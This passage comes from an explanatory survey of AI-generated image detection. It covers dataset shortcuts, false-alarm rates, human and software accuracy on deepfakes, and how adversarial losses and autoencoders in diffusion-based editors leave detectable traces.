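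ACEF does well on both kinds of test, partly because it uses a stronger vision network. Across the 18 generators, the competing detector DDA averaged 81.3% with DINOv2 and 91.7% with the largest version of DINOv3. ACEF averaged 95.5% with that same version of DINOv3.

### When the test collection gives away the answer

A detector can also score well by recognising how the researchers stored their pictures. GenImage, a widely used test collection, stores real photographs as JPEGs, which lose some detail when compressed, and fakes as PNGs, which do not. Pandey recounts that Grommelt and colleagues pointed out this problem in 2024, and that the fakes also come in only a few sizes. A detector trained on such pictures can learn to treat JPEG compression as a sign of a real photograph, and will then pass any fake saved as a JPEG.

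Li and colleagues show how much the format can matter. In one test, they saved the fakes as JPEGs at quality 96, which causes almost no visible change. Another test used the same three generators, apparently without this step. The table below shows results for SAFE, a detector that relies on fine detail.

| Detector | CycleGAN, before and after JPEG | StarGAN, before and after | GauGAN, before and after |
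|---|---|---|---|
| NPR | 96.1% → 76.6% | 99.3% → 67.4% | 82.5% → 42.2% |
| SAFE | 98.9% → 51.9% | 99.9% → 50.1% | 91.5% → 50.0% |
| UnivFD | 98.3% → 96.9% | 95.8% → 95.1% | 99.5% → 98.8% |

SAFE's scores of about 50% are what a detector would get by labeling every picture real. Compression may have erased the traces that SAFE and NPR rely on, or these detectors may have learned to treat signs of compression as evidence of a real photograph. The comparison doesn't show which explanation is right, but either would make a detector unreliable on JPEG files.

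Researchers introduced Chameleon as a harder and more realistic test, but Pandey found that picture width alone separates almost all of its fakes from its real pictures. All 14,863 real pictures are 500 pixels wide, compared with one of the 11,170 fakes. A rule that labels pictures of any other width as fake would catch 99.99% of the fakes with no false alarms. The real pictures may have been saved as previews instead of at full size.

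To test whether detectors exploit this, Pandey gave each fake the dimensions of a randomly chosen real picture, cropping and resizing it and saving it as a JPEG. This lowered SimLBR's detection rate from 84.0% to 75.8% at a 5% false-alarm rate. The extra processing could have caused the drop, so Pandey also made a control set of fakes, resized and compressed by the same amount but with their original proportions. Processing accounted for 5.8 percentage points of the loss, and matching the dimensions for only 2.4. SimLBR made little use of the shortcut, probably because it squashes every picture to the same square before analysing it. A detector that reads the file's dimensions could exploit the shortcut fully.

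The method used to remove a difference in size affects the result. In another collection, the real photographs were much larger than the fakes. When Pandey shrank the photographs to match, an experimental detector caught 4.4 percentage points more fakes than SimLBR. When he cropped them instead, it caught 9.7 points fewer than SimLBR.

### Aligned training data

Developers can avoid many of these shortcuts by making each training fake from a real photograph. AlignedForensics rebuilds the photograph with the autoencoder of a diffusion model. The copy looks almost identical to the original and has the same subject and size. If the developer also saves both in the same format, the detector has to learn from the traces the autoencoder leaves. AutoGAN earlier used a similar method to imitate CycleGAN's upsampling.

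In aligned data, the copies are slightly smoother than the originals, which can still give a detector an unwanted clue. Pandey therefore also trained a detector on blurred photographs labelled as real. Without the blurred photographs in training, its false-alarm rate on slightly degraded photographs from GenImage rose from 5.0% to 29.8%.

A detector trained with only one autoencoder also learns a narrow set of traces. AlignedForensics did better than UnivFD and C2P-CLIP on the web collections but scored only 55.3% on CycleGAN, whose generator works differently. Li and colleagues therefore made a second set of copies by shrinking each photograph to a quarter of its width and height, then enlarging it with SRGAN, a GAN that adds plausible detail to small pictures.

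Training one detector on both sets of copies did not combine their strengths. Weight changes that improved detection on one set often had no effect on the other, or worsened it. ACEF therefore trains a separate detector on each set, freezes both, and then trains a small network to combine their features. On the 18 generators, the autoencoder detector averaged 91.0%, the SRGAN detector 88.3%, and the combination 94.6%.

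Li and colleagues also trained ACEF on photographs in which only part of the picture came from a copy. This is useful for image-to-image deepfakes, where most of the scene may be real. On photographs where software had filled in a region, the largest version of ACEF scored 93.7%, against 86.6% for DDA with the same vision network and 69.7% for UnivFD. But ACEF analyses only a central crop of each picture, and the researchers had checked that the edited region was visible in it. An investigator would not know in advance whether the crop had removed the edit.

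### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms if fakes are rare. Suppose a website checks 100,000 pictures, of which 100 are fake, using a detector that catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real photographs. It would flag 95 fakes and 4,995 real photographs.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Real | 4,995 | 94,905 | 99,900 |
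| All pictures | 5,090 | 94,910 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 flagged pictures are fake, or 1.9%. In general, if p is the share of pictures that are fake, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

dp / (dp + f(1 − p)).

If half of the pictures are fake, as in many research tests, the same detector's alarms are correct 95% of the time. A journalist who already has good reason to doubt a picture may be closer to this situation than to the website's. Average precision also depends on the share of fakes, because precision falls as fakes become rarer. Wang and colleagues describe the measure as insensitive to that share, but their scores would be lower on a typical stream of uploads.

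A website can raise the detector's threshold to reduce false alarms, but it will miss more fakes. On the original Chameleon collection, SimLBR caught 84.0% of fakes with a 5% false-alarm rate and 75.6% with a 1% rate. If one picture in 1,000 were fake, the higher threshold would raise the share of alarms that are correct from 1.7% to only 7.0%. With the same share of fakes, a detector that catches 95% of them could flag no more than about one real photograph in 1,050 if half of its alarms are to be correct.

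The false-alarm rate can also change after the developer sets the threshold. Pandey took two detectors that rely on autoencoder traces and set their thresholds to flag 5% of real photographs. When he resaved the photographs as JPEGs at quality 75, those two detectors flagged 15% to 19% of them, while SimLBR's rate stayed close to 5%. At a false-alarm rate of 15%, the website in the example would wrongly flag 14,985 photographs, and fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct.

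## What people can and cannot see

Most people judge a suspicious picture by eye. They cannot see its frequency spectrum, but they may notice mismatched earrings or a cheek that is much smoother than the neck. Many such faults probably come from the design of the generator or its discriminator, though experiments have tested only some of these links.

### Visible faults and their causes

| Visible fault | Likely cause | Evidence |
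|---|---|---|
| Texture that repeats like tiles | The discriminator's patches are too small | Tested: enlarging pix2pix's patches from 16 to 70 pixels reduced the tiling |
| An animal that keeps its old outline | A patch discriminator, and a generator and cycle loss that favour changes of colour and texture | Partly tested: GANimorph changed all three and could alter shapes, and it did much worse with a patch discriminator |
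| A seam, or skin that changes colour at the edge of the face | Poor blending | Tested: without FSGAN's blending network, skin colour and lighting no longer matched |
| Soft skin on a swapped face | The network makes a small face, which the software enlarges | Inferred from how enlargement works |
| Mismatched eyes or earrings | No patch contains both sides of the face | Inferred |

The spectra of swapped faces fit the explanation for soft skin, but blurring could have had the same effect.

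Judging images in small patches cannot be the only cause of mismatched earrings. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) catalogued visible faults in 500 generated portraits, 100 from each of five generators. Three were GANs: StyleGAN2, its successor StyleGAN3, and GRAM-HD, from 2023. The others were Stable Diffusion 3.5, a diffusion model, and OpenAI's image generator in GPT-5. When a portrait from one of the GANs included earrings, the left and right ones were inconsistent more than half the time. Yet the discriminators of StyleGAN2 and StyleGAN3 score the whole picture. Perhaps earrings cover too few pixels, and vary too much between photographs, for a discriminator to learn that they should match.

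Odd pupils were much rarer. The annotators found none in the StyleGAN portraits and few in those from GRAM-HD and Stable Diffusion. A different annotator labelled each generator's pictures, so some differences between generators may come from the annotators, although one of the researchers reviewed all the labels.

### People and software on the same videos

In *FaceForensics++*, Rössler, Cozzolino and colleagues (2019) tested people and detectors on frames from the same collection of videos. They downloaded 1,000 YouTube videos, including news broadcasts and interviews, with uncovered, nearly front-facing faces, because turned or hidden faces made the editing software fail. They then altered the videos with four methods.

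DeepFakes, the autoencoder with a shared encoder and two decoders, replaced one person's face with another's and worked on faces only 64 pixels wide. FaceSwap also changed the person's identity, but with computer graphics, by fitting a 3D model to the face and blending in the other person's features. Face2Face used computer graphics to transfer an expression. NeuralTextures, a U-Net trained with pix2pix's patch discriminator, changed only the mouth region. The researchers trained three NeuralTextures networks for each manipulation and kept the one with the best-looking results.

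In one study, 204 participants, mostly computer science students, each judged 60 video frames, about half of them real. The frames came from videos saved without compression, with light compression that causes almost no visible loss, or with heavy compression. Each frame disappeared after two, four or six seconds, and the participant then answered "real" or "fake". The time limit made no significant difference.

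The best detector was XceptionNet, an image classifier retrained on real and altered faces. The table also includes MesoNet, a smaller network built to detect altered faces, and a simple classifier that used hand-designed measurements of neighbouring pixels.

| Who or what judged the frames | No compression | Light | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 68.7% | 66.6% | 58.7% |
| XceptionNet, face only | 99.3% | 95.7% | 81.0% |
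| XceptionNet, whole frame | 82.0% | 74.8% | 70.5% |
| MesoNet | 95.2% | 83.1% | 70.5% |
| Hand-designed measurements | 97.6% | 71.0% | 56.0% |

Heavy compression reduced the software's accuracy more than people's, and the classifier with hand-designed measurements became less accurate than people. XceptionNet remained much more accurate than people, but only when the researchers first cropped the picture to the face.

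The averages don't show the large differences between the four methods. The next table gives the share of frames that people and XceptionNet labelled fake. The frames in the last row are real, so labelling them fake is a mistake.

| Frames | People: none | People: light | People: heavy | Software: none | Software: light | Software: heavy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFakes | 77.6% | 78.2% | 73.2% | 99.3% | 97.5% | 93.4% |
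| FaceSwap | 76.1% | 74.8% | 64.3% | 98.4% | 96.8% | 87.4% |
| Face2Face | 49.6% | 50.2% | 43.9% | 99.2% | 97.7% | 88.1% |
| NeuralTextures | 32.3% | 30.8% | 39.1% | 98.6% | 92.2% | 78.1% |
| Real | 21.8% | 24.6% | 37.9% | 0.4% | 4.6% | 24.7% |

Participants in Rössler and colleagues' study could distinguish NeuralTextures fakes from real frames to a small degree when the frames were uncompressed, labelling 32% of the fakes and 22% of the real frames fake. The study describes human accuracy on NeuralTextures as below chance, but 50% is a misleading benchmark because participants tended to answer "real". Under heavy compression, they labelled 39% of the fakes and 38% of the real frames fake. Accuracy on NeuralTextures seems to improve with compression only because people became more likely to call any frame fake.

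The researchers suggest that people missed changes of expression because these alter the meaning of the picture less than a new face does and leave subtler flaws. The results for Face2Face support this, since it used no discriminator or other neural network and its fakes still went unnoticed about half the time. People missed NeuralTextures fakes even more often, but that may be because the method edited a smaller area and the researchers picked its best results. The experiment therefore cannot show how much the adversarial loss contributed.

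The comparison also favoured the software, because XceptionNet had been trained on hundreds of videos altered with the same four methods, while the participants had only a short introduction. Rössler and colleagues also made a separate set of 1,000 pictures with unknown resizing and compression. On this set, the version of XceptionNet trained on heavily compressed frames was 70.1% accurate overall and labelled nearly half of the real pictures fake.

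In *Is this real?*, a more recent comparison, people did better on deepfake videos than a FaceForensics detector, which again tended to label real material as fake. On still pictures of faces, a different neural network was highly accurate, while people performed at chance. The researchers suggest that movement gives people useful clues, such as inconsistencies from one moment to the next. Participants in the FaceForensics++ study saw only single frames, so they could not have noticed flicker.

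### StyleGAN2 faces and trust

Nightingale and Farid (2022), in *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*, tested portraits that StyleGAN2 had made from random numbers. They matched 400 of these with 400 real faces by age, race, gender and overall appearance. They asked 315 paid participants to judge whether each of 128 faces, shown one at a time, was real or synthetic. Average accuracy was 48.2%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

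Another 219 people learned about common faults beforehand and received feedback after each answer, but they still judged only 59.0% of the faces correctly.

Participants overwhelmingly recognised a few of the AI-generated faces as fake, according to Scientific American's *Humans Find AI-Generated Faces More Trustworthy Than the Real Thing*. This offers limited protection, because a forger can discard unconvincing fakes.

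A further 223 participants rated how trustworthy the faces looked, from 1 to 7. The generated faces averaged 4.82 and the real ones 4.48. Smiles do not explain the difference, since Lancaster University's *AI generated faces are MORE trustworthy than real faces say researchers* reports that 65.5% of the real faces were smiling, compared with 58.8% of the generated ones. Nightingale and Farid suggest that generated faces resemble an average face, which people tend to trust more.

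A later study, led by Alexis McGuire, added faces from a diffusion model. Its 169 participants were 58.4% accurate, according to Lancaster University's *AI faces trusted more than faces of real people warn researchers*. The participants found the diffusion faces less realistic than the GAN faces. But new participants rated the diffusion faces most trustworthy, at 4.70, followed by GAN faces at 4.36 and real faces at 4.03.

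### Newer generators are not always harder to spot

Guo and colleagues measured how well people could recognise portraits made by their five generators. They recruited participants online, assigned each to one generator, and analysed the results of 524 people. Before and after training, each person judged ten single portraits and ten pairs containing one real and one generated face. The real photographs came from FFHQ.

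About half of the participants received general training, which consisted of a five-minute video and ten practice questions covering all five generators. The others received a shorter video and five questions about their assigned generator only. The table's accuracy figures from before training combine both groups, and the gains are in percentage points.

| Generator | Year | Single portraits, before training | Pairs, before training | Gain on single portraits, general training | Gain on single portraits, specific training |
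|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 2020 | 57.2% | 62.0% | +11.1 | +10.4 |
| StyleGAN3 | 2021 | 65.2% | 67.0% | +6.7 | +14.1 |
| GRAM-HD | 2023 | 71.5% | 78.6% | +4.5 | +13.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 2024 | 88.6% | 94.7% | −6.8 | +8.0 |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 78.4% | 84.8% | +0.6 | +11.9 |

Faces from StyleGAN, the oldest generator, were the hardest to identify as fake. Guo and colleagues attribute this to the kinds of faults each generator leaves. More than half of the Stable Diffusion and GPT-5 portraits in their catalogue looked too perfect, which a viewer can notice at a glance. StyleGAN's faults were more local; many StyleGAN3 faces, for example, had small oval or diamond-shaped patterns on the skin that became clear only under magnification.

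The choice of real photographs may also have affected the results. StyleGAN2's standard face model was trained on FFHQ, so its portraits resemble the test's real photographs in framing, lighting and background. Stable Diffusion and GPT-5 generated images from text prompts the researchers wrote, and different prompts might have produced more ordinary-looking people.

The result for GPT-5 may not apply to pictures of people the viewer already knows. Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025) concluded in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs* that people could not tell such generated pictures from real ones.

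Specific training raised average accuracy for all five generators. General training made people worse at judging single portraits in the Stable Diffusion group, probably because many of the faults it taught people to look for were rare in those pictures. It also made people more likely to call real photographs fake in the StyleGAN3, Stable Diffusion and GPT-5 groups. Nobody took both tests without training in between, so practice may account for some of the gains.

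Five months later, 342 of the participants repeated the test they had taken just after training. Average accuracy changed by −7.3 to +6.4 points across the 20 combinations of generator, training and task, and none of the declines was statistically significant. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because each combination had only about 34 people on average and they judged the same pictures as before. Results on 20 new pictures followed a similar pattern, but Guo and colleagues did not formally compare them with the earlier scores.

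### Edited pictures keep most of the real evidence

The portrait studies by Nightingale and Farid, McGuire and Guo all used entirely generated faces, whereas an image-to-image deepfake can keep the pose, background and lighting of a real photograph. After training, 69.7% of Guo and colleagues' participants said they had looked for faults in the background, and 68.3% in accessories. They would find none there in a typical face swap, because the background, earrings and clothes come from the real photograph. The radiologists who missed altered tumours faced a similar problem, because nearly all of each scan was authentic.

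The crowd-worker tests of pix2pix and CycleGAN used translated pictures, but those systems date from 2016 and 2017. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) provides more recent evidence from inpainting, where software fills in a chosen region of a photograph. A diffusion-based inpainting program usually makes faint changes outside that region too, because its autoencoder compresses and rebuilds the whole picture. The researchers therefore made another version of the edited pictures with the original pixels restored outside the chosen region.

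They asked 153 people from ten countries to judge 20 pictures each, with no time limit.

| Picture | Share labelled "edited" |
|---|---|
| Real photograph | 28.4% |
| Ordinary inpainting | 63.8% |
| Inpainting with the original surroundings restored | 56.2% |

People were better than chance at recognising both kinds of edit. The filled-in region was the same in both, so the drop of 7.6 points suggests that people had partly relied on faint changes to the surroundings. TruFor, by contrast, did better on satellite images when original pixels surrounded an edit.

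Face swaps usually keep the original pixels around the face, as in the inpainting study's restored version. StarGAN and CycleGAN recompute the whole picture, as ordinary inpainting does. By analogy, a small face swap may give viewers fewer clues than a full-picture translation of similar quality, but the study tested neither.

Swapping only part of a face leaves even more of the original photograph in place. Reddy and Das (2026), in *RLDF*, tested detectors on such edits. They made over two million pictures with eight face-swapping methods. In most of these pictures, they kept only part of the swapped face, such as the eyes or mouth, and blended it into the original with a soft-edged mask.

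The new collection was harder for some detectors but not all. FatFormer had an AUC of 0.85 on fakes from eight other generation methods but 0.74 on Reddy and Das's collection, while ProDet's AUC rose from 0.57 to 0.89. All the detectors had trained on FaceForensics++, which also supplied the videos for the partial swaps, so familiar source material may have helped ProDet more than the small size of the edits hurt it.

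## The adversarial loss inside diffusion-based image editors

Most current image editors run on diffusion models, but developers still use discriminators to train parts of many of them, including the part that produces the final pixels.

### How a diffusion model edits a photograph

Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, moved diffusion from pixels to the compressed code of an autoencoder, which takes much less computation. An editor of this kind works in four steps:

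1. The encoder compresses the photograph. In a common design, a colour picture 512 pixels square becomes a 64-by-64 grid with four values at each position, so 786,432 numbers shrink to 16,384.
2. The software adds random noise to this code.
3. A neural network removes the noise in steps, guided by a written instruction such as "cover the street in snow".
4. The decoder turns the cleaned code into pixels.

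In the simplest version, adding more noise allows larger changes. A little noise leaves the layout intact, while a lot allows new shapes but may lose the person's likeness. Newer editors avoid this trade-off by keeping a noise-free copy of the photograph's code for reference. *FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025) starts from pure noise and supplies the original's code alongside it. *Semantically Aligned Gradient-Driven Context-Preserving Image Editing* (2026) describes a similar method.

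Kontext uses flow matching, the relative of diffusion mentioned earlier. If x is the code of the correct edited picture and ε is random noise, the training software mixes them as

z_t = (1 − t)x + tε,

where t runs from 0 (clean) to 1 (pure noise). The network v receives this mixture, the original photograph's code y and the instruction c, and minimises

E[‖v(z_t, t, y, c) − (ε − x)‖²].

Subtracting t times the network's output from z_t gives an estimate of the clean code. For a single value with x = 2, ε = −1 and t = 0.4, the mixture is 0.8 and the correct output is −3. The estimate is then 0.8 − 0.4 × (−3) = 2.

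When the code is almost all noise, many finished pictures could match it, and training with squared error leads the network to predict their average. The software therefore moves only part of the way towards the estimate, then predicts again. Each step leaves fewer possibilities, so the final picture can be sharp even though the first estimate was blurry.

### Why diffusion replaced GANs for most edits

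CycleGAN needs two collections of pictures and a new training run for every kind of edit. Batifol and colleagues instead trained one network, Kontext, on millions of pairs of related pictures with instructions, so users can describe the change they want. In one demonstration, Kontext removed an object from a woman's face, moved her to a street in Freiburg and then covered the scene in snow, while her pose and clothes stayed the same. In another, it redrew two cartoon birds from behind, a much larger change of shape than CycleGAN can make.

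The developers chose those examples, but they also collected 1,026 editing tasks from users and had people compare the results of several systems. Versions of Kontext ranked first for local edits, and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 for changes to the whole picture. Batifol and colleagues also trained Kontext to resist requests for non-consensual intimate images, the kind DeepNude was built to make.

GANs still have an advantage in speed. Kontext takes three to five seconds to make a picture 1,024 pixels square, whereas live video at 25 frames a second allows 0.04 seconds per frame. Lee, Kim and Ye (2025) write in *Single-Step Bidirectional Unpaired Image Translation Using Implicit Bridge Consistency Distillation* that diffusion methods for unpaired translation are not yet widely used in practice because they need repeated steps. Their translator needs one step and trains without an adversarial loss,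 so a GAN is no longer the only way to translate a picture in a single pass.

*One-Step Image Translation with Text-to-Image Models* (Parmar, Park and colleagues, 2024) reports how long several systems took to process 512×512-pixel images. CycleGAN took 0.02 seconds per image, and InstructPix2Pix, an early diffusion editor that follows written instructions, took 11.41 seconds. At those speeds, one second of video would take CycleGAN half a second and InstructPix2Pix nearly five minutes.

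### The discriminator that trains the decoder

The compressed code cannot hold every detail of a photograph, so a decoder trained only on squared error would blur fine texture, as Shirvani describes for variational autoencoders.

Rombach and colleagues therefore added a perceptual loss and a patch discriminator of the kind pix2pix uses. The discriminator learns to tell original photographs from the autoencoder's copies of them. If x is a photograph and x̃ its copy, the full objective is

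min over the autoencoder, max over D: L_rec(x, x̃) − L_adv(x̃) + log D(x) + L_reg.

L_rec measures the difference between the photograph and its copy, and the next two terms are the adversarial loss, computed with the discriminator D. L_reg keeps the values of the code within a convenient range. In one version its weight is only about one millionth, because a larger weight would make the copies less accurate.

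A patch discriminator suits decoding better than it suits image-to-image translation. The latent code already contains information such as the color of both eyes and the position of the roofline, so the decoder mainly has to add local texture.

After training the autoencoder, developers freeze it and train the diffusion model on its codes. The patch discriminator therefore influences how skin or gravel looks in the final image, but it never scores whether the edit makes sense.

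Batifol and colleagues also trained their autoencoder with an adversarial loss, and gave it 16 values at each position instead of four. On 4,096 photographs, its copies scored 31.1 decibels for closeness to the originals, compared with 25.0 for the Stable Diffusion autoencoder they tested, which means its squared error was about a quarter as large.

### Fewer steps through adversarial distillation

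Batifol and colleagues say that generating a picture usually takes 50 to 250 passes through the network. Distillation trains a faster "student" network to match the slower "teacher" in one or a few passes.

A student model that goes directly from noise to a finished picture has no intermediate steps to narrow down the possible results. Parmar and colleagues note that training it only to match the teacher's pictures often produces blurry images. An adversarial loss helps for the same reason it helped pix2pix.

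The "pro" version of Kontext uses latent adversarial diffusion distillation, which its developers say reduces the number of steps and improves the pictures. The "dev" version uses a different kind of distillation, but the adversarially trained decoder still produces its pictures.

*Distilling Diffusion Models into Conditional GANs* treats distillation as paired image translation. The teacher, a diffusion model, turns a grid of noise into a picture by a fixed calculation, so developers can make as many pairs of noise and picture as they need. The student, a GAN, learns to translate the noise into the picture, using a perceptual loss and a discriminator that works at several scales. On a standard test, the student did better than SDXL-Turbo and SDXL-Lightning, two other one-step models. *UFOGen* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) also combines diffusion with a GAN to make pictures from text in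 one step.

### CycleGAN-Turbo and pix2pix-Turbo

Parmar and colleagues started from SD-Turbo, a one-step version of Stable Diffusion, and trained it with the losses of CycleGAN and pix2pix. They called the results CycleGAN-Turbo and pix2pix-Turbo.

Parmar and colleagues first had to find a way to give the model a photograph. In a one-step model, the noise determines the layout of the picture, so supplying the photograph through a separate branch gives the network two conflicting layouts. They therefore fed the photograph in where the noise would normally go.

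Small details such as street signs and distant cars disappear when the encoder shrinks the picture, so the model uses skip connections like those in pix2pix's U-Net to preserve them. Most of the original weights stay frozen. Training adjusts the new connections, one input layer and LoRA adapters, which are small additions to the existing layers.

CycleGAN-Turbo uses the same generator in both directions and changes only the caption. To turn day into night, it receives the caption "Driving in the night", and to restore the original it receives "Driving in the day". If c_X and c_Y are the captions for the two collections, the cycle-consistency loss is

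L_cyc = E[rec(G(G(x, c_Y), c_X), x)] + E[rec(G(G(y, c_X), c_Y), y)],

where rec combines the L1 distance with a perceptual loss. There is also an identity loss. The two discriminators use CLIP's features, so they start with much more knowledge of pictures than CycleGAN's did.

Parmar and colleagues tested the systems on driving scenes. The "layout change" score in the table compares features of the input and output, and lower is better. An unedited picture would score 0, so the score is of little use without the FID.

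| System | Seconds per picture | FID, day to night | Layout change | FID, night to day | Layout change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CycleGAN | 0.02 | 36.3 | 3.6 | 92.3 | 4.9 |
| CUT | 0.03 | 40.7 | 3.5 | 98.5 | 3.8 |
| InstructPix2Pix | 11.41 | 80.7 | 2.1 | 89.4 | 6.2 |
| CycleGAN-Turbo | 0.29 | 31.3 | 3.0 | 45.2 | 3.8 |

CycleGAN-Turbo's advantage was much larger for turning night into day, where the generator has to generate details that are not visible in the night image. InstructPix2Pix was not trained on these driving scenes, which puts it at a disadvantage in FID.

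Crowd workers preferred CycleGAN-Turbo to CycleGAN in all four driving tasks, choosing it in between 54.1% (day to night) and 73.3% (removing fog) of comparisons. They also preferred it to InstructPix2Pix in every task except adding fog, where they chose it only 30.6% of the time. Parmar and colleagues attribute that result to InstructPix2Pix's more artistic fog.

The pretrained weights matter more than the new design. Starting from random weights instead raised the FID for turning horses into zebras from 41.0 to 128.6, far worse than the original CycleGAN's 74.9. Removing the skip connections and the joint training of the encoder and decoder left the FID almost unchanged at 40.1 but more than doubled the layout change, from 2.1 to 4.4.

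Pix2pix-Turbo learns from pairs of images, such as an edge drawing and the picture it came from. It made an image in 0.29 seconds, while ControlNet, a diffusion system that ran for 100 steps, took 18.85 seconds. The researchers compared image quality only by eye because the two systems had trained on different data.

Pix2pix-Turbo can also use noise to vary its output, whereas noise usually had little effect in the original pix2pix. It mixes the encoded drawing with noise in the proportion γ to 1 − γ, and multiplies the loss for departing from the correct picture by γ. When γ is 1, each drawing gives one fixed result. Lowering γ increases the influence of the noise and shrinks that loss, so the same drawing of a cat can give several different cats.

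The Turbo models take 0.29 seconds per picture, or about three frames a second, which is still too slow for live video on the graphics card in this test. Training with cycle consistency also takes a lot of memory because each picture has to pass through a large network twice.

### Cycle consistency over many steps

*CycleDiff* keeps the many steps of diffusion and applies cycle consistency at each one. It has a separate diffusion model for each image collection, such as cats and dogs. At every step, the model separates its noisy input into an estimate of the noise and an estimate of the clean picture's code. One translation network turns the estimated cat code into a dog code, and another turns it back.

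Much of the training comes directly from CycleGAN, including the patch discriminators, the least-squares loss, and the weights for the cycle-consistency and identity losses. To translate a cat into a dog, the software collects the translated estimates over 100 steps, then uses them to guide the dog model as it removes noise.

| Edit | FID, CycleGAN | FID, CycleDiff |
|---|---|---|
| Dog to cat | 107.7 | 26.5 |
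| Cat to dog | 85.9 | 49.8 |
| Man to woman | 67.8 | 43.5 |
| Horse to zebra | 77.2 | 43.8 |
| Summer to winter | 84.9 | 72.7 |
| Old to young | 43.5 | 40.7 |
| Map to satellite picture | 54.6 | 53.2 |

The largest improvement is in turning dogs into cats, which requires a change of shape. For changing age or turning maps into satellite pictures, the two systems score almost the same. CycleDiff also adds a perceptual loss and another term that CycleGAN lacks, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain comes from diffusion. Santa, a GAN, did better than CycleDiff at turning horses into zebras, with a score of 36.2.

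### Whether GAN and diffusion pictures share traces

Latent diffusion decoders also upsample, so they might leave traces like those of GANs, but two papers from 2026 disagree about whether they do.

*EviDet* describes upsampling as common to GANs and diffusion models, and says the traces transfer between generators. It cites the neighbouring-pixel detector NPR, which transferred to other generators after training only on ProGAN. In tests on diffusion generators it had not trained on, EviDet itself classified 97.7% of pictures correctly. But it also uses features from the vision network DINOv3, so this result is weaker evidence that upsampling traces transfer than it appears. NPR averaged only 76.5% in the same tests.

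Uddin, Tasnim and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *Do Transformations Reveal the Truth?*. They write that diffusion models build pictures by repeated denoising and lack the upsampling and spectral characteristics of GANs, so detectors that rely on those traces do much worse on diffusion pictures. Their results only partly support this. The table shows the accuracy of four earlier detectors, with ranges where a generator had three versions.

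| Detector | CycleGAN | Latent diffusion | GLIDE (diffusion on pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues' ProGAN detector | 85.2% | 54.0–55.0% | 60.8–65.7% |
| FreqNet | 95.8% | 65.6–99.6% | 85.7–97.4% |
| LGrad | 85.4% | 94.2–95.9% | 87.4–90.7% |
| NPR | 95.0% | 97.7–98.2% | 96.3–97.4% |

The first detector performed close to chance on latent diffusion, as expected from Uddin and colleagues' argument. But NPR and LGrad, which both look for traces of upsampling, did better on latent diffusion than on CycleGAN.

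Some upsampling evidence therefore probably carries over, though not the evidence that the first detector learned. Mandelli and colleagues found regular spectral peaks in all eight recent generators they examined, which supports this. The shared evidence cannot come only from the autoencoder's decoder, because GLIDE has no autoencoder and NPR still detected its pictures. Differences in file format could also have raised some of these scores.

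### Passing a picture through the autoencoder again

Latent diffusion leaves another trace that has no obvious counterpart in CycleGAN. Encoding and decoding a picture that came out of the decoder changes it very little, because the decoder can already produce that picture. A camera photograph usually changes more.

Pandey measured this by giving both the picture and its copy to DINOv3 and comparing their features. The score is

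s = −log(1 − cos),

where cos is the similarity of the two lists of features. A similarity of 0.999 gives a score of 6.9, and one of 0.99 gives 4.6. A higher score means that the picture changed less and is more likely to be generated. This test needs no training on fake pictures.

Pandey took 200 pictures from each generator and 200 real photographs matched to them in size, and set the threshold to flag 5% of the real photographs. Pandey matched the sizes both by shrinking the photographs and by cropping them, and the ranges below cover both methods.

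| Generator | Caught with its exact decoder | Caught with a near-identical decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.3 | 99.5–100% | 16.5–21% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 99–100% | 16.5–26% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 94.5–95% | 16–42% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 100% | 7–30.5% |

The two decoders for the first three generators share an encoder, and one is a further-trained version of the other. The official Stable Diffusion XL files include two autoencoders with slightly different weights. Pandey first tried the wrong one, which detected 7% of the pictures, and found the right one only after that prediction failed.

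This precision can help identify the software behind a picture, but it makes the test a poor way to show that a picture is authentic. A picture that changes a lot may be a photograph, or it may come from a decoder the investigator does not have. The test also found no signal in pictures from BigGAN, which has no autoencoder. Pandey did not test CycleGAN, pix2pix or CycleGAN-Turbo. The first two do not pass their pictures through a separate autoencoder, so the test would probably miss those pictures too. CycleGAN-Turbo uses Stable Diffusion's autoencoder, but with altered weights and added skip connections, so the standard decoder may no longer match.

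Ordinary processing also weakens the trace. Pandey trained two detectors on 5,000 real photographs and their autoencoder copies. One used only the picture, and the other compared it with a new copy. Shrinking pictures to three quarters of their size and saving them as JPEGs lowered the detectors' scores by 22.5 and 19.0 percentage points, respectively. A mild blur lowered them by 26.8 and 22.5 points, while SimLBR, which had trained on generated pictures, lost about 8. Pandey also trained on resized and compressed pictures, but this did not help on Chameleon's web pictures.

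*AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* found that detectors of local edits often rely on a trace spread over the whole picture instead of the edit itself.

The autoencoder trace is still useful alongside other evidence. Adding the score from Pandey's copy-comparing detector to SimLBR's score raised the share of fakes caught from 85.3% to 91.5% on GenImage and from 84.0% to 87.1% on Chameleon, with the threshold again set to flag 5% of real photographs.
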